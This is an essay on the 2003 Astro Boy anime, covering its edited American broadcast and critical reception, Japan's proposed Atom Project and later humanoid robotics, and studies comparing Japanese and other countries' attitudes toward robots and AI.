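The first reviews were enthusiastic. Bertschy, in *Astro Boy [2003]*, gave the series the top grade in every category and admired how Atom handles a rampaging power generator, relieving its pain by absorbing its excess energy. He had seen only the first episode, so his praise covers the animation and the premise but not how the series develops its case for robot rights. He also wrote that the makers had refused to let foreigners dictate how Atom solved his problems, which proved too hopeful, at least for the American broadcast.

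The series reached the Kids' WB network in January 2004. Ochanomizu became Dr O'Shay, Uran became Zoran, Atom's school friend Kenichi became Kennedy, and Kipp and Ena became Jake and Hannah. Cornelius writes that Sony removed several violent shots, replaced the music, cut some of Atom's more childlike remarks and gave him catchphrases such as "let's rocket!" It also cropped the picture and shuffled the episodes, so viewers met characters before the episodes that introduced them. The circus story that introduces Reno, for example, moved from eleventh place to twenty-second. Under the Radar's *Astro Boy* (2019), a review of the American discs, gives the setting as 2043, which would remove the link with the birthday.

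Toole (2015), in *The Astro Boy Next Door*, considers the rewritten dialogue a particular failing because it did not let Atom be wrong or feel doubt. Such doubt was central to what Konaka wanted, a robot who wrestles with what he is. Marc Handler has defended such changes in general, though not these ones, and the points he makes do not explain why Sony rewrote Atom's doubts. In Yuma City's *Interview with Marc Handler*, about an earlier Japanese import, *Saber Rider and the Star Sheriffs*, he says that American stations would not have bought the programme without cuts to the violence, and that local stations showed syndicated episodes in whatever order they liked.

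Toole remembers the series lasting five or six weeks on Kids' WB before it moved to cable, and says that the American run never finished. Astro Boy Wiki lists English-language dates for 29 episodes up to April 2004 and then none until May 2007, with the founding of Robotania on 15 September 2007 and the finale on 13 October. These dates are uncertain because the listing names no channel, so they may come from another broadcaster, and it assigns four episodes to a single day in March 2004. A boxed set of all fifty episodes went on sale in the United States in March 2005, but viewers who relied on television in 2004 saw the Blue Knight's introduction without ever seeing the war or the peace.

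Later critics disagreed about the argument. Toole, who had seen about the first two dozen episodes in a largely uncut Korean edition, calls the series his favourite version of Atom and praises its "surprisingly biting social commentary about robot rights". Friends of his who had watched to the end found it too dark. Under the Radar's reviewer complains that the series keeps repeating one moral argument, in which people must drop their prejudice or Atom must reconcile two sides, and calls the last four episodes infuriating. He concedes that the American editing may be partly to blame. But DVD Verdict, reviewing the same edition, praises the gradual shift from Atom's first discoveries about people to much harder moral choices.

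The complaint about repetition is fair for many of the self-contained stories, in which a bigot frames a robot and Atom uncovers the truth. It is less fair for the episodes about Steel Island and Klaus, where exposing a villain would not solve the problem. The Los Angeles Times' *Astro Boy as role model*, written when a computer-animated film came out in 2009, does not discuss the series' case for robot rights. It calls the series lavish but says it lacks the naive charm of the 1963 original, a quality close to what Konaka's American partners had wanted.

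## Robot research and public attitudes since the birthday

In August 2003, while the new series was airing in Japan, Macdonald's *Multi-Billion Dollar A.I. project pays Tribute to Tezuka* reported that Japanese researchers wanted the government to fund the Atom Project, a plan to build a robot with the mental, physical and emotional abilities of a five-year-old child. Its leading advocate, Mitsuo Kawato, worked at the Advanced Telecommunications Research Institute International (ATR) in Kyoto, where his team built robots to study the brain.

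### Kawato's Atom Project

Kawato explained his reasons that year in an article for ATR, summing up his method as "knowing the brain by creating brains". A researcher with a theory of how people learn to catch a ball can program a robot to follow the theory and throw it a ball. If the robot keeps missing, the theory is wrong or incomplete. The robot needs a roughly human body because the brain's solution depends on the eyes and arms it controls. Kawato argued in Time's profile *Mitsuo Kawato* that a mechanical brain close to a human one must have a mechanical body.

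His team already had such a robot, called DB (Dynamic Brain). It came out of the Kawato Dynamic Brain Project, which began in October 1996 with five years of public funding. DB was about 1.88 metres tall, and Kawato listed 24 things it could do, including juggling, air hockey and an Okinawan folk dance. It had learned many of them by watching people. But he conceded that no robot could yet match a two- or three-year-old at understanding conversation, making sense of a scene or moving smoothly.

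The Atom Project was supposed to get from there to a fully independent humanoid with a five-year-old's intelligence. Kawato thought Japan was unwell and its leaders were wasting huge sums on quick fixes for the economy. He wanted something like the American Apollo programme, which had given a discouraged country a goal anyone could understand. He also expected useful by-products in telephones, care robots and rehabilitation. Teflon pans, which he cited as an example of Apollo's legacy, were in shops before the programme began.

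A bigger weakness of the comparison with Apollo is that people could argue for years about whether a robot had the intelligence of a five-year-old, while everyone could see whether an astronaut had reached the Moon. Apollo's engineers also knew the physics they needed. Kawato wrote that science did not yet understand how the brain works, so the project had to discover this as well as build the robot.

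Because ATR was a telecommunications institute, he also described a use in communication. A husband in the United States and a wife in Japan play tennis together, each against a robot that stands in for the other. Signals take too long to cross the ocean for a rally, so each robot would need a model of the absent player's brain good enough to act for that person until the signal arrived.

Kawato's article gives no budget, but Macdonald, citing The Japan Times, put the request at 50 billion yen a year for 30 years, a total of 1.5 trillion yen, or nearly $13 billion at his exchange rate. One year's funding would have been ten times the annual value of Japan's home-robot production at the time. Honda had spent about $100 million over ten years on P-2, the walking humanoid it unveiled in 1996, according to MIT Technology Review's *Japan's Friendly Robots* (1999). The Atom Project would have spent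 that much in about three months.

Kawato's article gives the target for the robot as "within the next ten years", but Macdonald and Time both describe a 30-year project. Kawato probably told readers he hoped to finish in ten years but wanted secure funding for 30. The ten years are less likely to be a first stage of the thirty, because all three accounts give the same five-year-old child as the goal.

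Kawato also told Time that Atom's maker, Dr Tenma, had abandoned his robot because it could not grow, but "we know how to make our Atom learn." This does not quite answer Tenma's complaint, because DB could learn to juggle but could not grow taller.

### What the researchers built

There is no sign that the government ever funded the Atom Project on this scale. According to MIT Technology Review's *Humanoids for the Home* (2004), it was spending $28 million on robot development in 2004, about a fifteenth of the project's proposed annual cost.

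Work at Kawato's institute continued on a smaller scale. According to ATR's timeline, a project that ran from 2004 to 2008 held joint workshops with the Japan Science and Technology Agency's international programme and Carnegie Mellon University. Its main product was CB-i, a hydraulic humanoid the size of a person. Some of the researchers travelled to Sarcos, an American robotics company, to help develop it. They had a prototype in 2005 and the finished robot in 2007. They taught it to walk, keep its balance when disturbed and swing a bat. In one experiment with Duke University, they used a monkey's brain activity to generate a walking pattern in real time. Because the robot took its movements from another brain, it was closer to Kawato's tennis players than to Atom.

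None of this work produced a robot with the abilities of a five-year-old child. By 2009 another Japanese researcher, Minoru Asada, had a child robot called CB2. The Taipei Times (2009) reported that he hoped it would speak in basic sentences and match the intelligence of a two-year-old within about two years. The economy ministry had been more hopeful about the market than either researcher, and in 2004 it wanted humanoids to be common in middle-class homes by 2010. Mark Tilden, an American robot designer, objected that this meant building a half-million-dollar machine to wash the dishes. Gordon Cheng, who worked at ATR, answered that homes are already built to human scale and that people know how to deal with something shaped like a person.

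Autonomous robots now clean and make deliveries in public places such as shopping malls and stations, according to *How Do People Accept Robot in Public Space* (Zeng, Fechner and colleagues, 2026). *目標3* ("Goal 3"), a Japanese government strategy paper (Kuniyoshi, 2026), reports that developers, mainly in the United States and China, are also testing humanoids controlled by generative AI as guards and stock-takers in factories and warehouses.

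In 2003, Yasuo Kuniyoshi unveiled a humanoid robot that could leap to its feet from lying on its back. He now directs a national programme that has some of the long-range ambition Kawato wanted. The programme is turning to general-purpose humanoids, and his paper gives much the same reason as Cheng did, that people designed tools and buildings for human bodies. Ticong (2026), in *Japan Wants 10 Million AI Robots Operating by 2040*, reported on a separate national strategy that calls for 10 million AI robots by 2040, and neither plan uses a child as its benchmark.

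The Cabinet Office's *Moonshot Goal 3*, which sets the aims of Kuniyoshi's programme, includes a target of developing robots that over 90 per cent of people feel comfortable with by 2030. Its planners evidently think they still have to make the public comfortable with robots, although many people have said that Atom did this decades ago.

### What people credit Atom with

Takahashi (2003), an editor of ATR's magazine, wrote that most Japanese people feel positively about humanoids because they think of Atom, and that children who grew up with him had become robot researchers. In a tribute to the 1963 series, the Institute of Electrical Engineers of Japan credits it with spreading the idea of robots as "friends" and "partners" and with greatly influencing the engineers behind Japan's two-legged robots. Takanori Shibata, later known for the robot seal Paro, told MIT Technology Review in 1999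 that thanks to Atom, the Japanese think humanoids always help humans.

Takao Imai, the lawyer at the Takadanobaba parade, instead suggested that people already wanted to live alongside robots, and that Atom was popular because he suited that wish.

These statements combine three claims: that the story drew engineers into robotics, that it made the public fond of robots, and that the Japanese are fonder of robots than other people are. Any one of them could be true without the others. For example, a comic could inspire a few hundred engineers without making the public any fonder of robots.

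The claim about engineers has the best support, because some of them make it about themselves. MacDorman, Vasudevan and Ho (2008), in *Does Japan really have robot mania*, mention several robotics professors and students who said that robot heroes in manga had interested them in robots as children. Other researchers doubted such stories. People who already work on robots may remember the comics that fit their careers and forget the rest, and a famous cartoon is also convenient to mention to a journalist. Atom may well have influenced what some engineers wanted to build, but that does not explain why the humanoid boom came in the late 1990s. MIT Technology Review traced the boom to Honda's P-2, which prompted the government to start its own five-year humanoid programme. Honda's success also showed engineers that a humanoid robot could work.

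Showing that Atom changed the public's feelings about robots is much harder. A proper test would compare Japanese people who grew up with the story with similar people who did not, and would allow for the likelihood that children who already liked robots were keener to read about them. None of the country comparisons below does this.

### Are the Japanese unusually fond of robots?

Researchers have tested this claim directly, and the early results surprised them. Bartneck, Nomura and colleagues (2005), in *A cross-cultural study on attitudes towards robots*, gave a questionnaire to 53 Japanese, 24 Dutch and 19 Chinese participants, most of them students. The Japanese were significantly more worried about the effect of robots on society. This was only a first indication, because the sample was small and the Chinese participants were living in the Netherlands.

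In a later, larger study, *The influence of people's culture and prior experiences with Aibo* (2007), Bartneck, Suzuki and colleagues surveyed 467 people from seven countries about talking to robots, their influence on society and robots with emotions. Americans were the most positive overall. Bartneck and colleagues concluded that the Japanese were concerned about robots' social impact and especially about the emotional side of dealing with them.

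On a scale from 1 to 5, where higher scores are more negative, Japanese participants averaged 1.75 for interacting with robots. This was significantly less negative than the German and Chinese averages and close to the American average of 1.49. Only the Americans and the Dutch worried less about robots' social influence. But the Japanese had the most negative average of all seven countries on robots with emotions, at 2.84, although only the difference from Germany was significant. Yet these are the robots Atom should have made people comfortable with. The sample was unusual because about half the participants came from online communities devoted to Sony's robot dog Aibo.

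MacDorman and colleagues suspected that people might answer survey questions the way they thought others expected. Many Japanese people think of their country as robot-friendly and may repeat this in a survey. The researchers therefore combined a questionnaire with an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people sort pictures and words. Someone who sorts faster when robots share a key with pleasant words than when humans do probably associates pleasant things more strongly with robots than with humans.

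The participants were 479 academics at Indiana University and 237 at Osaka University. The Japanese had far more experience of robots, but both groups preferred people. On a scale from −3 (strongly prefer people) to +3 (strongly prefer robots), Japanese men averaged −1.76 and American men −2.23. In the sorting test, both groups associated pleasant words with humans to almost the same degree. Both also associated weapons more with robots than with humans, the Americans more strongly. The researchers saw no robot mania in these results, but professors are hardly representative of a country, and 95 per cent of the Japanese participants were men.

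People who knew nothing about robots felt warmer towards them than people who knew something. The authors suggest that they may have been imagining characters from popular culture, which would fit the idea that fiction makes robots likeable. But participants aged about 44 and over preferred people to robots more strongly than younger participants did. In Japan, this older group included many who had been children when the manga and the first television series were new. The age comparison pools both countries, so it is only weak evidence, but it does not suggest that the first Atom generation was especially fond of robots.

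*A Cross-Cultural Comparison on Implicit and Explicit Attitudes Towards Artificial Agents* (Diana, Kawahara and colleagues, 2022) found a similar split among 669 people. Japanese participants expressed more positive attitudes than Dutch participants, but the two groups' implicit responses did not differ.

The best recent evidence of Japanese warmth towards artificial agents comes from how people behaved in an experiment. In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (2025), Karpus, Shirai and colleagues had 600 people in Japan play one of two games for small sums of money and compared them with 604 Americans from an earlier study. Each person played once, against either a human or an AI.

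In the Trust game, the first player can end the game with 30 points for each player or hand the decision to the second player. The second player can then give both players 70 points, or take 100 and leave the first player with nothing. A second player who takes the 100 exploits someone who has already cooperated. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players choose at the same time, so cooperating is a risk. The table shows the share of people who cooperated.

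| Game and country | With a human | With an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Trust game, second player, Japan | 66% | 56% |
| Trust game, second player, United States | 75% | 34% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, Japan | 41% | 42% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, United States | 49% | 36% |

American players were much more willing to exploit an AI than a person, while Japanese players treated the two more alike. Japanese players who exploited an AI also felt guiltier about it, rating their guilt at 2.5 on average on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with 0.7 for Americans.

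Karpus and colleagues say in their abstract that this kind of exploitation is absent in Japan, but their data don't support so strong a claim. They calculate that the study had only a 23 per cent chance of detecting a gap of the size they observed there, if the gap was real. The safer conclusion is that Japanese players exploited the AI less than American players did in the Trust game. The Prisoner's Dilemma showed a difference in the same direction, but it could have been due to chance. The AI had no face or body, so the players were not reacting to anything that looked like Atom.

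Zeng and colleagues, by contrast, asked about a real kind of robot, a cleaning machine about a metre high. They showed a picture of it to 176 Germans and 169 Japanese and asked whether they would accept such robots in their city. Both groups were favourable, but the Germans more so (5.74 out of 7, against 5.44). The Japanese reported more fear and felt more physically and emotionally threatened, although they also expected to enjoy the encounter more. They had less experience with robots than the Germans, the reverse of what MacDorman and colleagues found among the academics in Osaka and Indiana. The two groups did not differ significantly in how much they wanted robots to be like humans. Because the study used a single picture of a cleaning machine, it is weak evidence of how people would respond to a robot companion.

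Studies of care robots have found the opposite. *Attitudes of Arab Family Caregivers in Israel Toward Robot-Delivered Care* (2025) summarises comparisons in which people in Japan were more positive than people in Ireland and Finland about using robots to care for the elderly. The results therefore depend on what researchers ask about. A Japanese person may feel guilty about cheating a computer program, welcome robot help for an ageing parent and still be nervous of a cleaning robot at the station. These studies contradict the general claim that the Japanese love robots, though some narrower versions of it may still hold.

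### Why a difference would not show that Atom caused it

Even a large and consistent difference in attitudes between Japan and other countries would not show how much Atom contributed to it, because Japan differs from a country like the United States in many other ways. MacDorman and colleagues point out that Japanese companies tended to retrain workers when they brought in robots, while American companies more often dismissed them, so Japanese factory workers had less reason to resent the machines. Government plans to use robots in elderly care could also make people see robots as useful. Other writers point to Shinto and Buddhism, which distinguish less firmly between living things and objects, though none of the Japanese researchers MacDorman and colleagues cite for this explanation admitted to believing in animism themselves.

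Karpus and colleagues use "culture" to mean only the country where a person lives, and they list language and economic and political circumstances among the possible causes of their result. The Japanese players may have cared more about their reputation, or imagined a human who would benefit from the AI's winnings.

Atom alone does not easily explain Japanese attitudes toward robots, since American children also watched him on television in the 1960s. Much of the story is about humans who exploit, ban or scrap robots, so readers would not have learned from it that people and robots get along easily. Imai's view that a public already hopeful about robots took to Atom fits the evidence at least as well as the claim that Atom created the hope.

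### Atom at school and in a new series

Shinjuku later made Astro Boy, its future envoy, a "special pupil" and enrolled him in primary school, according to Shinjuku City's 2013 newsletter. The newsletter doesn't give the year, but a child born on 7 April 2003 would have started school in April 2010. The enrolment was purely honorary, like his certificate from Niiza.

The ward also had a local currency named after Atom and a "100,000 horsepower" cider. A huge mural of Tezuka's characters went up under the railway at Takadanobaba station in April 2008. The ward's tenth-anniversary exhibition ran at the Shinjuku Historical Museum from 20 July to 1 September 2013. Admission was free, and the exhibition included original drawings and a display on why Atom had become the envoy. Tezuka's son Makoto gave a talk titled "Will Atom really be born?"

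In *Astro Boy Reboot*, a French-made series now in production and due in 2027, the schoolboy Atom hides the fact that he is a robot, unlike in earlier versions. He becomes the superhero Astro in secret because his father fears that tensions between robots and humans will make him a target, as Motamayor (2026), in *'Astro Boy Reboot' Brings Secret Identity Twist To Anime Icon*, reported from the Annecy animation festival in June. Tezuka Productions needed some persuading. Takahashi had written in 2003 that Atom differed from heroes like Superman in that everyone knew who he was, and that he won acceptance by working for good relations between humans and robots.

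Motamayor thinks the change suits Tezuka's themes of segregation, paranoia and bigotry, and a story about a robot who has to pass as human to be safe could make a strong case against prejudice. But his report mentions no robot law, campaign for rights or robot state. The makers describe a comedy about school, a crush and bullies, with a new villain in every episode. On this evidence, the series keeps the hostility that made robot rights necessary but may not address what rights robots should have. Atom will also find it harder to win people over by letting them get to know a robot, because his new classmates will think he is a boy.
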